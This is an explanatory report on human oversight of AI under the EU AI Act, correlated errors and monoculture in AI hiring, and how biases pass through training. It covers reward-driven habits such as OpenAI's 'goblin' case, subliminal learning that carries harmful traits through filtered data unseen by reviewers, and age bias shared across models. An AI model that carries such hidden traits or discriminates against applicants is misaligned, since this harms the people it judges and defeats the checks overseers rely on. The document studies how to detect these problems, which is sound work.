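Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit among these systems. Under the current text in the Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and stop and override it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

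Article 14 does not apply yet, because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Timeline*), and the change took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, most of which are still in development.

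Even then, many agents will fall outside these rules. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that agents don't necessarily count as high-risk, and the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't.

Where Article 14 applies, it rests on the assumption that people who know about automation bias can counteract it. One developer in the interviews agreed that trusting the agent about an unfamiliar software library was a weakness, but had little choice without knowing the library. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the provider has the duty to make reviewers aware of the bias, while the bias arises at the organisation that uses the system, where workload, motivation and management also contribute to it. That organisation must assign competent people to oversight, but Article 14 doesn't require it to make them aware of the bias. Enforcement is also difficult, because proving that a reviewer relied too heavily on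 the AI requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

The law generally requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face at a distance, before anyone acts on it. Two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6% of errors would together catch about 25%. Becker and colleagues report conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces the rare-target effect.

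Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight they are assigned. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show that its planned form of oversight works, and that the public then have a say before adoption.

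### Whether to keep a human duty

One reason to keep a person responsible is accountability. A company that can blame its software has less reason to correct it, and making a named person or office responsible gives regulators and courts someone to question. Another reason is contestability, which means that people affected by a decision can challenge it. The European Commission observes that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether, for example, a job applicant was treated unfairly. A person with authority can consider facts the system didn't have, give reasons and reverse the decision.

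None of this requires a person to approve each action in advance. A duty to approve can give false assurance, as the Cigna case suggests, and can shift blame onto the clerk who gave the approval, even if the employer allowed only five seconds per case.

The evidence favours Green's condition that an organisation that counts human approval as a safeguard should have to show how many planted errors its reviewers catch. The organisation can remain responsible for the outcome however many they catch.

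Complaints also suit human attention better than approval prompts do. Mistakes are common among the cases a complaints clerk handles, and the customer explains what went wrong. But customers can only complain about mistakes they know of. Anna Novak will notice that her $89 never arrived, but the other customer may never learn about the mistaken flag, even when an employee refuses their next return because of it.

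## How one model's bias repeats across many decisions

Copies of one model may make no more mistakes than the same number of human clerks, but their mistakes tend to occur together. These *correlated errors* make the number of mistakes harder to predict, and they can harm the same people repeatedly.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that agents make n decisions and that each has a probability p of being wrong. On average, np decisions are wrong, however the errors are related. But the variance, which measures how far the number of errors tends to stray from that average, depends on the correlation between errors. Let ρ be the correlation for any two decisions. At 0, an error in one tells an overseer nothing about the other. At 1, the two are always both right or both wrong. Then:

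variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each decision adds p(1 − p) to the variance, and each pair of decisions adds 2ρp(1 − p). A million decisions form about 500 billion pairs, so even a tiny ρ has a large effect. For a million refund decisions with an error rate of 1%, the average is always 10,000 errors, but the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, changes greatly:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the number of errors |
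|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | about 9,950 |
| 1 | about 99,500 |

If the errors are independent, the shop can be fairly sure of having between 9,800 and 10,200. With a correlation of 0.01 between errors, the standard deviation is almost as large as the average, so the shop can't rely on the average.

Even a correlation of 0.01 can describe serious uncertainty about a model. Suppose the shop installs a new model that is equally likely to have a disposition that gets every refund right or one that gets 2% wrong. The expected error rate is 1% and the correlation is about 0.01, but after a million decisions the shop has either no errors or about 20,000. More decisions don't average this out, because every copy has the same disposition. In relative terms, the error count is about as unpredictable as it would be over 100 independent decisions.

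The formula simplifies by assuming the same correlation for every pair. Two wrong refusals of customers with halting English are more closely related than a wrong refusal and a payment to the wrong Novak. The formula also doesn't account for whom the errors affect. A model that wrongly refuses the same kind of customer every time could make close to 10,000 errors every year, and the stable total would look reassuring.

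### Ten firms and one applicant

Suppose a qualified person applies to ten firms, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting the application. If the firms err independently, the probability that all ten reject it is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If they share one model that always gives the same answer, the probability is 1 in 5.

The average applicant receives two wrong rejections either way. With independent firms, most applicants receive between one and three and can still get an interview elsewhere. With the shared model, a fifth of applicants receive ten and the rest receive none. *Systemic exclusion* is rejection by every decision-maker a person applies to. A *monoculture* exists when many organisations decide with the same model or very similar ones.

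Real firms fall between these extremes. If all ten firms make the same decision on one applicant in ten and decide independently on the others, the correlation between any two firms' decisions is 0.1. All ten then reject about 1 applicant in 50, nearly 200,000 times as many as if they decided independently on every applicant. Other patterns of dependence with the same correlation would give different rates.

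Randomness in a model's answers also helps applicants a little. If a shared model rejects a particular application 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that all ten firms reject it.

### How the idea developed

The word "monoculture" comes from agriculture, where one disease can destroy a whole region planted with a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the model behind this result. Two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate shared one. Each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, but in some cases the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own. This can happen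 because, with a shared ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the list, whereas its own ranking would add new information about the remaining candidates.

Firms can also share errors without sharing a model. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) report in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure in 2022 of how far separate systems exclude the same individuals, and that the results supported the hypothesis that this happens more often when systems are built on the same data or the same pre-trained model.

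Cohen and colleagues show why shared data can have this effect. Suppose a group of qualified people makes up 1 in 10,000 of the population, and ten firms train separate models on the same 10,000 records. The records have a 37% chance of including nobody from the group. All ten models may then reject its members, because nothing in the data sets them apart from unqualified people. Retraining with different random settings would not help. With five times as many records, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. If each firm had collected its own 10,000 records, the chance that all ten sets would miss the group would be about 1 in 22,000.

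### How often different models make the same mistake

Companies might avoid these problems by using different language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of models. Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the ranking on HuggingFace had answers from 349 models to 12,032. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

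When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across different companies and designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

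Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When all 20 firms used the same model for the same job, 75% got none. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but much less than independent judgement would have. Some firms picked the same model by chance, and some rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so 20% is not a rate of wrongful exclusion.

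*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found a similar pattern in written answers. It compared open-ended answers from 23 models and from people in 13 languages, using a score that is higher when two texts are more alike. The average score was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from different models, and 0.657 for answers from different people. Switching models therefore gives more variety than asking the same model again, but less than asking another person. However, similar answers are not necessarily wrong.

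### The dispute over measurement

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%, so their results match on 58%. Now suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each independently gets 40% of the hard ones right. Each still scores 70% overall, but their results match on 76% of questions.

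Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two sets of multiple-choice answers. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 study. They used a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then looked for agreement between models that these didn't explain. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

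But the method has to infer how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated, because the method treated any question they all missed as a hard one. As they added models from other companies, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They conclude that the HuggingFace models show some monoculture, since they cluster by developer and model family, but that the Helm data is inconclusive.

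This dispute is mainly about why models fail together. If all the models misjudge people with unusual careers, the method will count those people as hard cases. The reason for the failure makes no difference to an applicant whom every firm has wrongly rejected, but it does affect the remedy. Changing models may help if the models share a blind spot, but it won't help if the application lacks information that any reader would need.

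How often every model rejects the same person also depends on the task. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models, including leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks. It found that the models were similar but exclusion with no recourse was rare. Rewording the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's decisions.

### Ten models and two applicants

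Unlike these studies, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) isolates a bias against a particular group in hiring, and also examines when in training the bias appeared. The researchers tested ten models from ten developers, each in a *base* version trained only on general text and a version that had also been through post-training.

Each prompt described a job vacancy and two applicants and asked which applicant to interview. The researchers generated the vacancies and applicants from data on real ones in 76 occupations that mostly require a bachelor's degree. They made eight versions of one applicant in each pair, changing only the name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation year, to suggest someone under 35 or over 45. The other applicant stayed the same. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the varied applicant listed first in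 half the trials and second in the rest. With ten pairs per occupation, each model version made 121,600 decisions.

The researchers counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. Base models excluded 5.6% of applicants in this way, and post-trained models excluded 17.3%. If each model had favoured one of the two applicants at random, the figure would have been about 1%.

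Most of the increase came from better agreement about qualifications. How well applicants' job titles, degrees and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models' choices. Base models are also a weak standard of comparison. A model that always picked the first applicant on the page would be of little use to an employer, but it would contribute nothing to exclusion because it would choose each applicant exactly half the time.

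The researchers varied applicants' ages while keeping their qualifications the same, so qualifications can't explain the differences between age groups. Post-training lowered the interview rate of older applicants relative to younger ones by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the ten models shifted in this direction, and all ten post-trained models favoured younger applicants, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. The results for race and gender were less consistent. Post-trained models slightly favoured Black and female applicants on average, but a few unusual models accounted for much of the change.

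A small bias that nearly all the models shared had a larger effect on exclusion. On average, 20.1% of older applicants were passed over by at least nine of the ten post-trained models, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Yet demographics explained only 1.6% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, so someone reading individual decisions would probably not have noticed the pattern.

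The developer of one model family, Olmo, has published versions from several stages of post-training. The disadvantage for older applicants rose from 5 points in the base model to 10 points after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Later stages hardly changed it. Matching applicants' qualifications to the job also improved most during supervised fine-tuning. Bone and colleagues therefore suspect that this stage is the main source of both effects, but they warn against inferring too much from one model.

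All ten models were small and open, with between 14 and 35 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and could run on a single processor. Employers may well use much larger commercial models, which this study did not test. The study also described applicants in short lists of facts rather than full résumés. When the researchers asked for a score from 1 to 10 instead of a choice between two people, older applicants were still at a disadvantage, but the exclusion rates for the groups of applicants rose to between 47% and 55% for post-trained models. The direction of the age bias is therefore more reliable than any particular exclusion rate.

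Human employers discriminate too, but less uniformly. Bone and colleagues cite a large 2022 American field study in which employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, though the gap varied widely between employers. An applicant treated unfairly by one firm has a better chance at the next.

### Is monoculture harmful in itself?

Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics have exaggerated the dangers. Their main reply on exclusion is that the number of jobs is fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Even when firms share an algorithm, a candidate rejected by one can be hired by another, because the first firm's second choice becomes the next firm's first choice. Calculations that give a job to every applicant above a threshold assume that there are more jobs when firms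 use different algorithms.

This is a good objection to applying the ten-firm example to hiring. It also changes what the 17.3% figure means, because each prompt in that study led to exactly one interview. Post-training therefore can't have reduced the number of interviews. It made the models agree more often about who should get them.

But many of the decisions that agents make aren't competitive in this way. The kitchen shop can give Anna Novak a refund even if another customer has already had one, and an insurer can approve or deny every claim in a day. If shops share a model that is too suspicious of halting English, more people in total go without refunds. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion can grow where opportunities aren't exclusive, giving film awards as an example, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Interviews aren't exclusive either, since 20 firms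 can all interview the same person, but Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is usually worth little unless it leads to a job.

A fixed number of jobs also doesn't determine who goes without one. Hedden and Raghavan show that if nothing is known about the algorithms, so that any ranking is equally likely, a shared algorithm is no more likely than a varied set to leave a whole group jobless. They add that this result depends on what is known about the algorithms. In the hiring study, the rankings weren't random, and all ten post-trained models were biased against older applicants. If the models employers use share this bias, older applicants will receive more of the rejections even though the total stays the same.

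However, the finding doesn't show that using ten different models is better than using one. The ten models came from ten developers and still shared the bias, so an employer who switches suppliers may change very little. A single shared model might even be easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination is easier to detect when outcomes depend on one algorithm's ranking than when they depend on many algorithms and the order in which firms hire.

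Critics also worry that a shared algorithm would leave the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent performance. That is true of most of what determines a ranking, but an applicant can't change a graduation year, so an age penalty persists even if the rest of the application improves.

Hedden and Raghavan are more persuaded by the argument that independent algorithms bring more information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that made separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate of the same quality. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. This suggests that a monoculture can work well if it combines many sources. But the simulated estimates had independent errors, while the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that real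 models' errors are correlated. Averaging ten models with the same age bias would preserve the bias. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that such combinations are practical, because someone would have to repeat every firm's work.

Perhaps the most compelling objection, in their view, is that a monoculture may stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing that candidate to anyone. Groups that learn separately are less likely to all make the same early mistake. In the shop's case, if a model refused every doubtful claim written in halting English, there would be few examples of such claims turning out to be honest. Platforms can limit the problem by occasionally trying options that look worse, and many do.

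### Small dispositions, many decisions

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) extend the argument about scale beyond hiring and refunds. By *character*, they mean the stable dispositions that affect how an AI system handles ethically significant choices, such as how readily it defers to a user or challenges a reckless plan. They compare developers to recruiters choosing the personalities of humanity's future workforce. They argue that small differences in character could have enormous effects across hundreds of millions of interactions. For example, a disposition that changes the outcome of one conversation in 1,000 changes 300,000 outcomes in 300 million conversations.

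Askell and Carlsmith raise a similar concern in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They want people to be able to find and correct a model's flaws "before they proliferate".

The main objection is that developers have less choice than this suggests. Customers will abandon a model that refuses too much or lectures them, so competition may push all developers towards similar characters, or lead them to let customers choose the character. Users' instructions also limit a model's influence, especially in tasks with a checkable answer. A chief executive who has decided how to spend a budget will probably not change the plan because an AI adviser phrases its doubts a little differently.

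MacAskill and Davidson accept that these pressures narrow the range of possible characters, but argue that developers still have real choices. Companies with different cultures can all succeed, and users often don't know exactly what they want. Competition also has little effect on behaviour in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, where one decision could matter enormously. Early choices may last, because people come to expect what the first systems did and AI systems help develop their successors. Governments will eventually make demands about how powerful systems behave, and agreeing on those demands in advance could prevent conflict.

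These arguments are plausible, but they are forecasts, and the essay doesn't measure how much any disposition has changed outcomes. The hiring study offers a limited test of the competition objection. Competition should remove a bias if customers can see it and it costs them money. An employer comparing the versions of Olmo would see that the post-trained one matched applicants to jobs better, and would have good reason to choose it. But that version also disadvantaged older applicants nearly twice as much, and the employer would be unlikely to notice, since the people it passed over would never come to an interview.

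## How a model acquires biases and passes them to later models

To remove an inherited bias, a developer has to know which stage of training it came from, because correcting the wrong stage may leave the cause in place.

### General text and example answers

In the hiring study, one model's bias against older applicants doubled during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned from example answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a different conclusion about cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. They measured 32 of these biases by asking models two versions of each question. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked in the neutral version what percentage to allocate to some purpose, and in the other version they first asked whether the model intended to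 allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

The researchers took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of example answers that developers had used to fine-tune them. They trained each model on each set and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds. If the biases came from the example answers, models trained on the same set should have similar bias scores, but if the biases came from the first stage of training, the similar scores should be among models with the same base.

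The scores depended mostly on the base model. On a measure that is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are perfectly separate, grouping the models by base gave 0.104, by example answers 0.028, and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

A score of 0.104 is still weak grouping, and the two base models differ in design as well as in the text they learned from. The base models also showed little bias before fine-tuning. On one test of how prior beliefs distort logical reasoning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After their usual fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50, and swapping the example answers mostly left the signs unchanged. The first stage therefore seems to influence the direction of a bias, while fine-tuning makes it appear. The conflict with the hiring study is thus smaller than it looks, and an audit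 of the base model alone could find almost no bias.

### Ratings from people and from other models

Itzhak and colleagues did not test ratings, which pass on whatever the raters happen to prefer, including agreeableness.

Developers often use another model to judge a model's answers during training. In a common method, the model in training writes several answers to one prompt and the judge scores each. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, then makes the answers with positive results more likely. Suppose a judge gives four refund emails 0.80 and four slightly more formal ones 0.81. The standardised scores are −1 and 1, the same as if the judge had given 0 and 1. A slight preference can therefore steer training when nothing else separates the answers.

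Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge could pass on a preference unrelated to the answers it scored. A small model in training wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred, say, elephants scored them. The model saw nothing that the judge wrote. The researchers compared it with an identical model whose judge preferred a different animal. They ran 48 versions of the experiment, discarded two, and found a clear shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of the remaining 46.

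The shifts were small. A typical shift changed the odds between the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several versions the animals the models chose hardly changed. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. But when they used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies appeared in the answers of the models being trained.

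### A habit that OpenAI traced to its source

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but both words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

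This time, OpenAI found that the words were concentrated in responses from Nerdy, a personality that ChatGPT users could select and that came with an instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

The instruction explained some of the playfulness, but not why words such as "goblin" became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally tended to give higher scores to the outputs with the words.

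Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy instruction. But as the words became more common under that instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. The model uses the same numbers in both conditions, so training in one can change its behaviour in the other. OpenAI describes a loop that could then spread the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the word "goblin".
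3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it produces during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

Even a mild preference can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose "goblin" appears in 0.1% of answers, selection keeps those answers twice as often as others, and each new model copies the rate in its training data. The word then appears in about 3% of answers after five rounds and about half after ten.

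OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples of both words. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them, but this doesn't change the model itself.

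A harmless verbal habit is useful evidence because anyone can count it. Goblins have little reason to appear in most answers, so a rise in mentions points to training rather than a change in what users ask. OpenAI also had the usage data, rewards and training outputs, which outsiders lack. Even so, about four months passed between the first count and the end of the Nerdy personality. The search of GPT-5.5's data also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which a filter for the first two words would have missed. It found frogs too, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

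The case does not show that serious biases spread as easily. Raters and safety tests may penalise an insult or an unfair refusal, whereas probably nothing in training penalised mentions of goblins. OpenAI also inferred the spread from matching trends, and does not describe retraining a model without the reward to confirm it. However, a serious bias could be much harder to find. A refund agent's unfair requests for more proof, for example, contain no odd word to search for.

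### Traits that pass through unrelated data

OpenAI could filter out mentions of goblins because the word appeared in the data. A model can also pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They call this *subliminal learning*.

Their experiments used *distillation*, in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. Both started as GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers instructed the teacher to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers 30,000 times. A filter discarded any answer that was not a plain list of numbers, and the researchers trained the student on 10,000 of the rest. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. It named owls 12% of the time before training and more than 60%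 of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

More worrying traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This teacher also wrote number sequences, and the filter removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered sequences gave harmful answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

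In a more realistic test, the same teacher wrote out its reasoning for school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted 56% of the teacher's work, removing wrong answers and anything that another model flagged as suspicious. The student still gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits in the filtered data. They read the most common outputs themselves, asked a language model to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether its preferences changed. None of these methods reliably found such references.

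### Why the starting model matters

In these experiments, preferences passed reliably only between models with the same starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o transmitted preferences to each other, and an OpenAI developer has said that they share a starting point.

An imaginary model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, shows why this could matter. Suppose its liking for owls equals a, the number sequences it writes depend on a + b, and both numbers start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, so a + b also becomes 1. The student starts as the same model and is trained only on the teacher's sequences. Because a and b affect the sum equally, this training raises both to 0.5. The student now writes the same sequences as the teacher and has half its liking for owls. If the student were a different model whose sequences depended on b − a, the same training would lower a and make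 it like owls less.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Δ_T be the small change that training made to the teacher's numbers, and Δ_S the change that one small step of imitation makes to the student's. If both models started from the same numbers, then:

Δ_T · Δ_S ≥ 0

The dot product on the left is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction, and zero when they are at right angles. Imitating the teacher on any data therefore moves the student towards the teacher or, in exceptional cases, sideways. The theorem covers only a single, sufficiently small step. It doesn't estimate the effect of long training or rule out transfer between models with different starting points.

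### Disputes about the mechanism

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a simple explanation for this transfer. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love owls shifts the activations in roughly the same way each time, as if someone had added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector. The student learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its sequences, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. For some animals, adding the vector did not change the model's stated favourite, and preferences for those animals did not transfer either.

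Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found this kind of shift only when they added a vector to the teacher directly. When the teacher had a written instruction instead, its students acquired the preference without the shift. The two teams used different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Hadley and Gultepe argue that the link between owls and particular sequences is an accident of the model's numbers. To test this, they added the same random noise to the teacher and the student. If the link depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened the transfer, but the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another.

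A single vector also doesn't explain every case. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters by learning from unrelated data. The best steering vector raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, while subliminal learning raised it to 59.8%.

Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains a small addition to the model's original numbers and leaves those numbers unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the numbers. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% when it had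 none.

Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) observed it after training all of a model's parameters. This shows that low-rank training isn't strictly necessary, but their main model, Pythia-160M, is very small and has not been through post-training, so the result doesn't show how often the effect would occur in a commercial model.

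### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also challenge the claim that transfer requires a shared starting point. They found statistically detectable, though usually much weaker, transfer between models that differed in their starting numbers, training text, size and design. Two other studies found the same. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained students on number sequences from malicious teachers in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million sequences from a teacher instructed to love cats.

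| Study | Measure | Same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia students with a stronger preference than every control student | 97% | 19% |
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious answers from a Qwen student | 45.2% | 0.4% with a Llama teacher, 0% with a Gemma teacher |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Answers naming cats, with a Qwen teacher | 57–80% | A few percent, with a Llama student |

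The transfer was also weaker than the 19% in the first row suggests. Among the students that beat every control, the probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 points for students of the same model.

Other kinds of training data carry traits between models more easily than number sequences do. In one form of distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that this method passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. They also cite two earlier studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. Using a teacher from another family therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

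### What filtering misses and other checks find

Suppose a developer trains a new refund model on transcripts from the old one, which was too suspicious of customers with halting English. Knowing this, the developer deletes every case that involves such a customer. If both models start from the same base, the remaining transcripts might still pass on the suspicion, and someone could read all of them without finding anything wrong. The experiments described here mostly measured favourite animals, harmful answers and simple skills, so it is uncertain how strongly a bias in refund decisions would transfer. They do show, however, that a model can pick up unwanted traits from data that looks clean.

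Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also examine where models and training data come from. A developer could learn from such records whether a teacher and student share a base model, but not which traits passed between them. Companies routinely train new models on the outputs of earlier versions.

A model can sometimes find a hidden trait that people can't. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) look for the instruction that would best explain a dataset. They keep the model fixed and adjust a list of numbers that takes the place of its system prompt, to make the dataset as probable as possible. They then ask the model to put this artificial prompt into words, and keep the sentences that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the result named the teacher's favourite animal. An earlier method that also asks the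 model to describe an artificial prompt succeeded 17 times, and seven other prompt-search methods never did.

The method works before training, and it is sensitive enough to have found traits even in datasets that had failed to change a student. It will therefore flag some data that would have done no harm. In the main test, the teachers also had a written instruction for the method to recover. A bias that a teacher acquired gradually in training may not be as easy to describe.

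Developers can also inspect the student after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes how to identify inherited traits from the change in the student's numbers, without access to the training data. Testing the student's behaviour is simpler, but a test for one expected trait can miss what the student learned. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. The results of Nief and colleagues suggest that a test can also miss a trait because it may appear under a customer's system prompt but not under the tester's.

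Developers may also be able to block a trait during training. Liu and colleagues penalised the student whenever it moved too far towards a particular trait. This cut malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% in a Qwen model without reducing its accuracy on the main task, although a Llama model lost about four percentage points of accuracy in the animal experiments. The developer must choose the trait in advance, so the method offers little protection against a bias that nobody has thought of.

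## How bias passes from deployed systems to people and records

A biased model can spread its bias even if nobody trains another model on its outputs. People who work with it may start to make decisions the way it does, its decisions enter records that later decisions rely on, and other agents read what it writes.

### Errors that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labelled each of the first 60 samples positive or negative. It labelled 50 correctly but mislabelled all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The correct answer was visible in the picture, and people working without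 the AI misjudged these samples only about 6% of the time.

In the second experiment, 100 people had the AI's help with the first 60 samples and 99 did not. The assisted group misjudged 35% of the samples on which the AI was biased. Both groups then judged 25 more samples without it. The assisted group still misjudged 18% of the samples of that type, compared with 5% for the unassisted group. The bias also extended to five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. The assisted group put an average of 2.9 of the five in the category that the AI's bias favoured, compared with 2.2 for the unassisted group.

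A third experiment, with 197 participants, tested whether practicing without the AI first protects people from its bias. Those who began alone misjudged 7% of the critical samples, then 37% once the AI began advising them. Those who began with the AI misjudged 37% with its advice and 33% after it was removed. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, but noticing was not enough to prevent these errors.

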